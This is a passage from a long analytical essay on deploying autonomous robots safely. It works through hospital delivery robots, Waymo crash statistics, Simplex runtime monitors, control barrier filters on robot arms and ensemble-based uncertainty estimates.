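They gathered these principles from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a student workshop. They report no trials, so it is hard to say how much the principles improve a robot's performance. The slow-down rule also fails if the robot confidently classifies the patient as laundry, because nothing then triggers it. People who favour restriction would also accept much of this behaviour, since looking, waiting and calling a porter have foreseeable outcomes. The two sides disagree about prodding and about whether to send a robot at all into places where surprises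 are certain.

### When nobody can wait for a prediction

In Schiaffonati's gas-leak example, rescuers cannot tell in advance which of two kinds of robot will do better. If they waited for a reliable prediction, they would send neither. People would then have to search the building without a map and without knowing where the victims are, and nobody can predict how that would go either. Every option has an unpredictable outcome, so the rescuers cannot use unpredictability to choose between them.

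This conflict is likely to grow. Alexis (2020), in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy*, draws on work with robots in underground mines and nuclear facilities, and expects robots to be less able to predict what they will encounter as they take on critical work in harder settings. Robots would often spare people the most danger in those settings.

Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are. When the planets are farthest apart, a controller who notices a hole in a rover's path is looking at a picture 22 minutes old, and the order to stop takes another 22 minutes. By then, a rover moving at four centimetres per second, far slower than a person walks, would have covered more than 100 metres. If controllers instead approved each metre separately, at 44 minutes per exchange, 100 metres would take about three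 days. A mission that has to cover ground therefore needs a rover that can choose part of its own route, over terrain nobody has seen up close. Gammelli and colleagues make the general point that autonomous robots cannot rely on continuous human supervision to resolve every contingency.

A rover that misjudges a slope wrecks itself, which is expensive but injures nobody. Rovers show that some useful work is impossible without unsupervised decisions, but they don't justify taking risks with patients. Search robots are a harder case because they may bring rubble down on a trapped person. The justification for taking that risk is that the person will probably be worse off if no robot comes.

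### Deployment as an experiment

If rescuers cannot predict how robots will perform, they can at least set up the first uses to learn from them. Schiaffonati calls such trials explorative experiments. They test a machine against the job it has to do, for example by comparing the number of victims the robots locate in a given time with the number in the building. A scientist testing a theory in a laboratory decides beforehand which factors to vary and holds the others fixed. A rescue team cannot do this in a damaged building, so it gains control gradually, as it learns which features of the setting matter.

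Schiaffonati compares this with testing a painkiller. Doctors mainly want to know whether the drug reduces pain with few side effects, and they can find that out without a full theory of how it works. She considers ordinary trial and error unsuitable for fragile or critical machines, such as flying robots that cannot survive many collisions. Simulation helps, but engineers often do not know why some of its results carry over to the real world. She thinks a strict precautionary rule is too cautious because it would stop any technology whose effects are uncertain. She would introduce robots gradually, monitor their effects on people and keep improving the design.

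This makes the people near the robot part of the experiment, so Schiaffonati adds 16 ethical conditions from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Seven of them concern avoiding harm. Rescuers must first learn what they can in laboratories and other controlled places, then use the robots in small buildings without victims, and only later in larger areas with victims. They must monitor the robots throughout and be able to stop them, for instance with a large red button. Two more conditions require that society can reasonably expect to benefit and that everyone knows who is responsible for each part of the experiment. The remaining seven protect people's autonomy and require that the risks be divided fairly.

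Several of these conditions address the complaint that bystanders never agreed to take part. Because victims trapped under rubble cannot sign a consent form, Schiaffonati would have a democratically legitimate body approve the trials, invite former victims to help plan them, and let any conscious victim refuse to be carried by a robot. The conditions address the complaint about irreversible harm less well. For such harm, the last condition provides only for compensation, such as an insurance payment, which does nothing for a victim who has died.

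Schiaffonati calls the conditions provisional and accepts that some cannot apply in some circumstances. This flexibility suits disasters, where nobody could meet all 16 conditions, but a company could also use it to drop an inconvenient condition and still call its product launch an experiment. She also notes that a robot's designers are often its testers, so the people judging the results usually want the robot to succeed.

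A hospital could introduce its delivery robot in the same way. It could run the robot at night in an empty corridor, then by day with a porter walking beside it, and only then let it travel alone.

### How much a clean record proves

The hospital would still have to decide when it had seen enough to take the next step. Schiaffonati thinks the uncertainty in a disaster is too severe to assign probabilities. But a delivery robot meets thousands of obstacles in much the same corridors, so the hospital can measure how often the robot touches a person and use a simple rule to judge how much evidence a record without failures provides.

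Let p be the chance of a failure in one encounter. If encounters are independent and p stays the same, the chance of getting through n encounters without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Suppose we call a record surprising when its chance is below 5 per cent. The borderline value of p then satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n · p ≈ 3 and

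p ≈ 3/n

A robot with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing that record. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 3/n.

A delivery robot that gets through 600 encounters without touching anyone probably touches people in fewer than one encounter in 200. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the hospital would need 300,000 encounters without contact, which would take more than eight years at 100 a day. One contact in n encounters would raise the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

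In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles of driving. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n of about 275 million, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death just to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

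The death rate for human driving has changed little since 2014, staying between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the requirement would fall from 275 million miles to about 224 million. Driverless fleets, however, have grown much larger. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has reported driving more than four million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months.

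The rule assumes that neither the machine nor its surroundings change. A car's record in dry weather is little help in predicting how it will drive in snow, and a software update changes the car slightly. Strictly, the count should restart after each update, and for a robot that keeps learning in use it could hardly start at all. Waymo pools the miles from successive software versions and relies on separate tests before each release. This is a practical compromise, but the newest version has always driven fewer miles than the total.

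### The robotaxi record

Robotaxis are less necessary than rovers or rescue robots, because human drivers can do the same job. Companies have an obvious financial motive to deploy them. Waymo runs nearly 4,000 cars and sells more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The public case for robotaxis therefore rests largely on crash rates. Because deaths are rare, researchers mostly count less serious crashes, which give useful numbers sooner.

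*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a comparison by researchers outside Waymo. It is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. The researchers started from the crash reports that operators must file with the federal government, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many reports described contact so slight that an ordinary driver would not have reported it, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only the incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 159 of 736 incidents, 64 of which involved Waymo cars operating without a driver.

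Those cars had travelled about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06, excluding freeways for both. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The judgements about police reports were subjective, but the authors counted doubtful cases against the robotaxis. The difference varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

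Waymo supplied its own mileage figures, and the comparison covers no other company because the others publish too little. Cruise had 41 comparable crashes in driverless operation, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate without its mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the same year one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo's good record is therefore poor evidence about the rest of the industry.

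Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covered 271.3 million miles in five urban areas by June 2026. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death (about three instead of 58). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. The first covered 7.1 million Waymo miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

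These percentages depend considerably on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are defensible, but they contribute to a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues, who used a wider urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes, arrived at 1.27. Waymo's cars do better than either figure, but anyone quoting the size of the improvement should say which human benchmark it is based on.

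Some critics cited by Infobae say the comparison sets new cars with expensive sensors against an average fleet that includes old ones, and so mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance claims offer a partial check on this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human-driven cars in general and 90 per cent lower than for the newest ones, so modern equipment seems to explain little of the gap. The study is not fully independent either, because the reinsurer Swiss Re led it in collaboration with Waymo.

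According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that safety dashboards can work as public relations because totals understate unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand. IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues add that beating the human average does not make a car safe, since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

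The evidence on deaths is still thin. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. By their figures, human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance and have a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo has since driven more than five times that distance, and says this is still not enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

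### Individual victims and rare disasters

Even if further research confirms these figures, a robotaxi may still injure a pedestrian whom a human driver would have avoided. It is no comfort to her that the technology spared other people. She never agreed to trade her safety for theirs, and a lower average injury rate does not show that anyone was entitled to make that trade for her.

Defenders of deployment can answer that nobody knows beforehand who will be hit. If robotaxis reduce the risk for every group of road users, then everyone had reason to prefer them in advance, including the person who is later hit. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer with cyclists and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists, so no group seems to face more risk for the sake of the others. For cyclists, however, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 19 per cent higher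 than that of human drivers, though this was based on only three crashes and the true rate could be far lower or far higher. The argument therefore depends on how reliable the figures are for each group, and it leaves open what the operator owes the pedestrian afterwards.

Human drivers also put pedestrians at risk without their consent. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record. If the cars are safer, delaying them also harms people. Waymo estimated that its cars, driving four million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. It also cites a RAND model in which deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm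 than waiting years for much safer ones.

Waymo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the model assumes that the early cars are already safer. Companies can confirm this only by driving a great many miles, so somebody has to accept the risk before the evidence exists. Starting with only a few cars and a human supervisor in each reduces that risk, but evidence then accumulates more slowly.

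Crash rates are least informative about rare disasters. A human driver's mistake usually involves one car and whatever it hits, whereas thousands of robotaxis can share the same software fault. A fault that caused one accident every 10 billion miles and killed 100 people each time would add one death per 100 million miles, not far below the present human rate. But there is a less than 3 per cent chance that it would have appeared in Waymo's first 271 million miles, so the record would almost certainly look the same with or without the fault.

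Defenders of deployment have to rely on measures that limit how many people a fault can hurt, even if nobody has foreseen the fault. Operators can enlarge a fleet slowly, install each update in a few cars before the others, and keep a way to halt every car, although stopping a whole fleet at once causes other problems.

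## The case for limiting what a robot can do instead of predicting what it will do

Engineers can limit the harm from a single robot without predicting what will go wrong, just as operators can for a fleet. They can let the robot's software choose any route and any response to an unfamiliar object, but build the robot so that it cannot cause the worst harm. For example, if a delivery robot's motors are too weak to break a bone, engineers don't have to predict whom it will bump into to prevent that injury.

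Limiting what a robot can do still requires predictions, but easier ones. Engineers must know how hard the motors can push and how quickly the brakes work, which they can measure thousands of times in a workshop. They don't have to predict how a neural network will classify a pale shape on the floor.

### Limits built into the machine

The most basic limits apply to a robot's weight, speed and strength. A robot of mass m moving at speed v carries energy

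E = ½ · m · v²

At 1.5 metres per second, the 100 kg delivery robot has about 113 joules of kinetic energy. Halving its speed would cut this to about 28 joules, a quarter of the original, while halving its weight would only cut it in half. Lowering the speed is also easier, since the hospital only has to change a setting. Even a very slow robot can crush a patient against a wall if its motors keep pushing, so it also needs a limit on force.

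Some manufacturers rely heavily on such limits. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Brad Porter describes the wheeled robots his company, Cobot, is developing to push carts in hospitals and sort factory parts. They move at walking speed, and their grip is too weak to shatter things. Another company, Dexmate, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base to keep the robot from tipping over.

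Humanoid robots are harder to limit in this way because they can fall on someone even when they are standing still. The two-legged 4NE1, made by the German company Neura Robotics, weighs 80 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres in a fall, the fall releases about 630 joules, more than five times the energy of the delivery robot at full speed. A speed limit doesn't reduce that energy, and cutting the power may cause the fall. Neura's founder says that after a fault the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization is studying the problem and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. Until then, manufacturers are working out their own solutions.

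### Fences and mapped streets

When designers cannot make a machine harmless, they can keep people away from it. Factories have long done this with industrial arms. If something unexpected happens on the production line, human supervisors step in, according to Gammelli and colleagues.

The same method works for machines with much less predictable software. According to Mint, Agility, an American company, has humanoid robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Even someone who doesn't understand the software can see that a worker outside the cage is safe from the robots' bad decisions as long as the walls hold and the door stays shut.

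A fence can also exist only in software. Researchers tried this in a simulated warehouse built for a robotics competition, where a program checked the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human operator against limits derived from safety standards. A virtual fence costs less than a cage and can follow the worker around, but unlike a sheet of plastic, it stops working if the sensors fail.

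Restricting cars to mapped streets gives weaker control than either. Waymo's cars should rarely come to an unfamiliar junction, but the company cannot stop a child from running into the road.

### Stated operating conditions

A fence is one way to enforce a robot's operating conditions, which can also cover weather, lighting, speed and tasks. The delivery robot's conditions might be dry, level floors, speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, and trips between the pharmacy and the wards. Its manufacturer would make no claim about its safety outside those conditions.

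Most deployed autonomous systems already work under substantial restrictions, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Marie Farrell and three colleagues organised for 30 participants. These systems operate in a bounded place, perform only simplified functions, or deal with only a few kinds of people. A robot that maintains solar farms, for example, works on a fenced site, and a drone that finds and sprays fires on the walls of buildings is still confined to simplified settings. The claim is the judgement of specialists who discussed case studies and did not count deployed robots, but it is consistent with what Waymo and Agility do.

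The participants consider many of these restrictions good engineering because they make it possible to deploy a robot safely and to certify it. They also warn that a robot's reliability in the conditions it was tested in is not evidence that it will be reliable in others. Conditions can change even within the same building. If the hospital replaces a wooden door with a glass one, which some laser scanners detect poorly, somebody has to notice that the engineers' tests no longer apply to that corridor.

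### How far away the robot must begin to stop

Some safety conditions are simple enough for a robot to check many times a second. Suppose the hospital requires that the delivery robot never be moving when it touches a person. To obey, the robot has to start braking while the person is still some distance away.

Let v be the robot's speed, t its reaction time, a its braking deceleration and u the speed of a person walking straight towards it. The robot takes t + v/a seconds to stop and travels v·t + v²/(2a) in that time. The person keeps walking, so the robot must begin to stop when the distance between them is

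D = v·t + v²/(2a) + u·(t + v/a)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the robot travels 0.30 metres before the brakes act and another 0.56 metres while braking, so it stops in 0.86 metres and 0.95 seconds. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 1.52 metres in that time, so the robot must begin to stop when the person is about 2.4 metres away.

Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that measures the distance to the person and applies the brakes at 2.4 metres. If the navigation software cannot override the monitor, the robot will not run into the person, whatever route the software has chosen. This holds even if the software has classified a patient as laundry, because the monitor only has to detect that something is there. The person may still walk into the robot after it has stopped.

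The result depends on every number in the calculation. If a wet floor halves the braking, D rises to about 4.1 metres, and a monitor set to 2.4 metres brakes too late. For a visitor running at three metres per second, D is about 3.7 metres. If a nurse stepped out of a doorway one metre ahead, the robot couldn't stop in time from full speed, so it would have to pass doorways at just under 0.6 metres per second.

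The calculation covers only moving collisions, so the monitor does nothing about a robot that parks in front of an emergency exit. It also doesn't stop a robot from giving one patient's medicine to another, which could easily be more dangerous than a bump.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

The braking monitor is a small example of the Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Engineers originally wanted the architecture as a safe way to test new controllers on critical machines and update the software of machines already running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a complex controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple controller with verified behaviour, and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine. In the corridor, a neural network steers, and the simple controller brakes when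 the monitor triggers it.

The simple controller only has to keep the robot safe or bring it back to safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. It doesn't have to deliver medicines. This is why the architecture appeals to people who have to approve machines. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that would concentrate verification on the simple controller and the monitor, so that a system could be certified even though its main controller is too complicated to verify.

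The hardest part to design is the rule for switching between controllers, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). The monitor must hand control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the robot within the safe set, the states that its designers have declared acceptable. But if the monitor switches too early, the robot seldom uses its better controller.

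Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a switching rule on a delivery robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. The robot had to stay within one metre of its planned path, as it would on a pavement. The researchers computed the positions and headings from which a simple steering controller was certain to bring the robot back. Every 0.05 seconds, a monitor predicted where the complex controller's command would take the robot, and it switched to the simple controller if the predicted position and heading were not among those computed. To provoke a failure, they reversed the complex controller's steering.

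In an idealised simulation, predicting one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path in 4,000 runs. When the researchers added wheel slip and sensor noise, it strayed by as much as 3.3 metres. Predicting five steps ahead reduced this to 1.2 metres, which was still too far. With ten steps, or half a second, the robot stayed within 0.9 metres. Tests on the physical robot suggested that ten steps was about right, and the system also protected a controller that had learned by imitating demonstrations.

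The mathematical proof was correct for its equations, but they did not include wheel slip. The half-second look-ahead came from simulations with only ten runs per setting, so it might not be enough on ice. Fifteen steps kept the robot within half a metre, but the simple controller then took over earlier than it needed to. Jäger and colleagues restored a little of the complex controller's freedom by giving the monitor two simple controllers, a slower one that could rescue the robot from more positions and a faster one to finish the recovery. The complex controller could then stray 0.44 metres on average before a simple one took over, compared with about 0.4 metres when only one simple controller was available.

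A monitor also has to know where the obstacles are. Sha worked on this problem for cars with Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*. Their safety layer uses a laser scanner and a geometric method that detects an obstacle without identifying it. Detection is certain if an obstacle of height y at distance x satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the method. A low obstacle is therefore certain to show up only when it is close, and the car must drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. A patient lying under a blanket is a low obstacle too, so a hospital using this method would have to set its robot's speed with such a patient in mind.

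The group's earlier system could respond to a missed obstacle only with a full stop. It treated the whole field of view as the car's own lane, so it also braked for obstacles in the next lane. The newer system takes lane boundaries from the car's learned software and only releases the throttle for an obstacle in a neighbouring lane. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection works independently of obstacle detection. But if both learned functions fail at once, the newer system can be riskier than the old one. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, which is fairly realistic on a motorway but unrealistic in a hospital corridor.

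Engineers disagree about how far to separate the monitor from the software it checks. The designers of a robot for inspecting nuclear plants want the safety and control systems to be physically separate, with enough redundancy to survive faults. Nvidia has announced a safety system that stops humanoid robots in unsafe conditions. Its robotics director, Amit Goel, told the Wall Street Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" should communicate often. Frequent communication can prevent needless stops, but it can also let errors spread between the two.

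A machine that cannot stop, such as an aircraft, needs a different kind of fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace verifying the fallback controller in advance. In their case study, groups of F-16s flown by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

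### Filtering each action

Simplex replaces one controller with another, which is a drastic response when a robot arm has come slightly too close to a glass. A mathematical filter instead changes the chosen action as little as possible, so the arm can continue.

To build a filter, engineers define a function h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The function is at least 0 exactly when the state is in the safe set. For a robot driving towards a wall, h could be the distance to the wall minus the required clearance. At each time step, the filter permits an action only if

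h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose. If the proposed action fails this test, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes.

Suppose γ is 0.1 and the filter runs ten times a second. When h is 2 metres, its next value must be at least 1.8 metres, so the robot may approach by up to 0.2 metres in a tenth of a second, or 2 metres per second. The delivery robot can't go that fast, so the filter changes nothing. The maximum approach speed falls to 1 metre per second when h is 1 metre and 0.5 metres per second when h is half a metre, so the robot slows gradually as it nears the boundary. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier. With γ = 1, the filter would require only that the next state be safe, and the robot could drive at full speed almost to the boundary.

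Applying the condition k times in a row gives

h after k steps ≥ (1 − γ)^k · h at the start

If h is at least 0 at the start, the right-hand side is never negative, so the robot never leaves the safe set. The argument doesn't depend on how the software chose its actions, so it is as valid for a neural network as for a hand-written program.

The argument assumes that a permitted action always exists. A robot ten centimetres from a wall and moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second will hit it even with full braking. Engineers have to exclude such states from the safe set by including the stopping distance in h, as the hospital's monitor does.

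The filter also needs an accurate model of the robot to calculate h(next) before the robot moves, and accurate sensors to calculate h(now). If the sensors overestimate the distance to the wall by 20 centimetres, the filter lets the robot get 20 centimetres closer to the wall than it should.

Disturbances, such as a wheel slipping or a visitor leaning on the robot, weaken the guarantee by an amount engineers can calculate. Suppose a disturbance can lower h by at most w in each step. The robot may leave the safe set, but h stays above −w/γ as long as the filter can still find permitted actions. If w is one centimetre and γ is 0.1, the robot can intrude by up to ten centimetres, so engineers can add ten centimetres to the clearance. This works only if they know w, and it is difficult to estimate how hard a visitor might push.

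Jäger and colleagues, who favour Simplex, also point out that a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, which makes the robot jerk and wears out its motors. The calculation may also take too long or find no solution. For complicated machines with limited motors, finding any suitable h is still an open problem.

### Filters on learned robot arms

Researchers have recently tested filters on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the banana", into movements of a robot arm. These models can do many tasks, but training alone doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid the things around it.

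*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space and computes an h that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. Its filter checks points all over the arm and on any object the arm is holding. In simulation, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent. The network's task completion rate also rose, from 49.1 to 55.5 per cent, partly because a collision can ruin a task.

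The improvement was uneven. In a group of tasks that varied the object to pick up, the success rate fell from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent. The filter sometimes pushed the arm off its course, and the network then tried to pick up something the filter blocked it from touching. But even in this group, the share of tasks that the arm completed without a collision nearly doubled, from 20.8 to 38.2 per cent.

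Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, enclosed a simulated arm's gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and used a filter to keep them away from a camera-tracked object. Collisions fell from 65.62 to 27.27 per cent of episodes, while task success barely changed, from 62.93 to 61.38 per cent. On a small physical arm, the filter reduced contact with the obstacle from 11 of 16 episodes to 3. The arm completed its task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it, but 16 episodes are too few to measure either effect precisely.

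These collision rates are not directly comparable with those of Wilkinson and colleagues, because the two teams defined collisions differently. Agarwal counted any episode in which the obstacle moved more than a millimetre out of place. The filter cut the share of episodes with recorded contact between robot and obstacle from 53.85 to 13.17 per cent.

The robot arm still hits things, although the mathematics appears to rule this out. Agarwal explains that the guarantee requires a stationary obstacle, exact knowledge of its shape and position, and continuous control, and the working system has none of these. If the filter finds no permitted action, the system carries out the network's original command, so protection can lapse when it is most needed. Better cameras would help only a little, since in one set of tests, giving the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion reduced the collision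 rate only from 22.44 to 18.43 per cent.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute their remaining collisions to obstacles the sensors did not detect, objects slipping in the gripper, and quirks of the simulator. They add that even with perfect sensing, the filter cannot prevent a collision with a fast enough obstacle, because the arm would have to move faster than its motors allow. In a demonstration on a physical arm, the filter kept the arm away from a person and a ball that repeatedly got in its way. This shows that the method can run in real time, but a few demonstrations cannot establish a collision rate.

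### Harms that nobody put into the formula

A filter protects people only from harms that somebody has thought to describe. Agarwal's ellipsoids, for example, do not cover the arm's elbow and upper arm. Engineers could easily add a rule against stopping within two metres of an emergency exit, but a hospital that listed collisions might not think of exits until an inspector found the robot parked in front of one.

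Defenders of this approach can reply that harms are much easier to list than situations. A delivery robot can strike, crush, trap or fall on a person, or block an exit, and an engineer could list those harms in advance. This is the best argument for limiting robots. It works well for physical injuries but less well for the gradual changes a robot brings about. For example, porters may stop checking the corridors, and no limit on the robot's speed or distance would prevent that.

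Other harms depend on what an action means to the people involved. A laser scanner can measure whether the robot is two metres from a visitor, but not whether the robot is intruding on a family who have just had bad news. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a robot that should "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate", and says that such properties are difficult even to define.

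Engineers can sometimes replace a question about meaning with a measurement, although no such measurement exists for politeness. To prevent a wrong delivery, the robot could keep its drawer locked until the barcode on the medicine matches the one on the patient's wristband.

Engineers could also state the rule in words and train a neural network to enforce it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that such filters reduced collisions overall and worked more reliably when they received the exact state of the simulated scene. When they relied on camera images and language, collision rates remained high in a grabbing task and a wiping task. A learned filter also brings back the original problem, because engineers would be using one network they cannot fully verify to restrain another.

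Even geometric filters depend partly on learned software. In Agarwal's system, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, and in 6 of 624 episodes it named the wrong object, so the filter protected that one instead. To let a physical robot arm pick up a banana, Wilkinson and colleagues used a learned detector to find the banana and remove it from the map of obstacles. If the detector mistook somebody's hand for the banana, the filter would let the arm touch the hand.

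### Limits that leave the robot little to do

Tight limits can make a robot safe but nearly useless. In a corridor 2.5 metres wide, almost everyone who passes the delivery robot comes within 2.4 metres of it, so under the hospital's rule it would stop for each of them. On a busy ward, it might stand still for much of the day. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot could wait until a person was about 0.9 metres away before it began to stop, but each trip would take three times as long and some people would still pass closer than that.

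The robot arms had a similar problem. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the arm avoided the obstacle but failed to finish its task in 21.94 per cent of episodes, up from 1.50 per cent. A factory might accept that for a while if a person could finish the job, but a hospital waiting for medicines might not.

As a compromise, the hospital could let the delivery robot travel at full speed in an empty corridor but limit it to 0.3 metres per second near people, which would keep its kinetic energy to 4.5 joules. The robot would no longer have to stop for everyone, but the hospital would have to give up its rule against contact while the robot is moving and accept an occasional gentle bump. Whether that is acceptable depends on the patients, since a bump is a much smaller risk in an outpatient clinic than on a ward where people are recovering from hip operations.

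Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to loosen the limits. Some plan to put humanoids in people's homes, according to Mint, and few people would buy a household robot confined to a Plexiglas cage. Without a cage, people's safety depends much more on sensors, monitors and filters, which are less reliable than a plastic wall. For example, slowing down near people protects them only if the robot detects them, and a braking distance calculated for a dry floor is too short on a wet one, so the robot has to detect that the floor is wet.

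## Whether a robot can recognise that it cannot predict an outcome

When the delivery robot brakes too late on a wet floor, its software has predicted the correct stopping distance for a dry one. A rule that allowed only predictable decisions would not have prevented this unless the robot could detect that its prediction was unreliable. Alexis calls it a key necessity for robots to recognise when they cannot deal with a situation, or even survive it, so that they can change or suspend the mission.

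### A rule the robot could apply

To follow the proposal, the robot needs a test it can run before it acts. Let s be what its sensors report, a the action it is considering, and p̂ its estimate of the probability that a leads to an unacceptable outcome. The robot may act only if

1. p̂(unacceptable outcome | s, a) ≤ δ, and
2. the estimate p̂ can be trusted in situation s.

The hospital chooses δ, the risk it accepts per decision. If the robot makes 100 risky decisions a day and δ is one in 100,000, it should cause, on average, at most one unacceptable outcome every 1,000 days. δ has to be small because the risks accumulate. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues calculate that a 10 per cent risk of disaster per action becomes a 93 per cent risk over 25 actions (1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93).

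The first condition compares an estimated probability with δ. Suppose the robot's recognition network gives the pale shape in the corridor a one-in-a-million chance of being a person. That is well below δ, so the condition allows the robot to push. But if the network's training data included no patients under blankets, that estimate is unreliable.

The second condition is supposed to catch this, but it is much harder to check. If the same network also estimates how reliable its predictions are, the same gap in its training affects those estimates. Engineers can add a second network to assess the first, but they need some reason to think the second one works when a patient is lying on the floor.

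The check can also come from outside the robot. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary driving systems that perform equally well on average. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so anyone with a map or a weather forecast can predict quite well when they will fail. The failures of two others follow no simple pattern. A hospital should prefer a robot whose failures do follow one. If a robot fails only on wet floors, a moisture sensor may be enough to satisfy the second condition.

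### Comparing several models

A common way to check an estimate is to train several models on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and compare their predictions. The predictions are usually similar for situations that were common in the data. They tend to differ for unfamiliar situations, because the data had little influence on those predictions.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses disagreement to protect a robot arm that has a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after a given action. The paper shows how such a model can fail, using a simulated car that must stay out of two areas. The training data contained no examples of the car entering the second area. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would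 suddenly jump to a safe place elsewhere. An action filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car enter the area.

Seo and colleagues therefore added a group of smaller networks that each predict the next state, and measured their disagreement as

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Suppose two models have to predict whether the shape on the floor is a person. If both give it a 50 per cent chance, the average is also 50 per cent, both terms equal one bit, and u is zero. The models agree that the available information cannot settle the question. If one model is certain that it is a person and the other is certain that it is laundry, the average is again 50 per cent, with an entropy of one bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of zero. Now u is one bit, which indicates that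 the models lack knowledge.

The system treats any predicted step with a high u as a failure that must be avoided, like a collision, and a fallback controller steers the arm back towards familiar states. Seo and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a physical arm. In one task, a person operated the arm remotely to play Jenga, pulling blocks out of a tower. The training data lacked most of the ways the tower can fall. The researchers report that the filter detected danger early and proposed safe actions instead.

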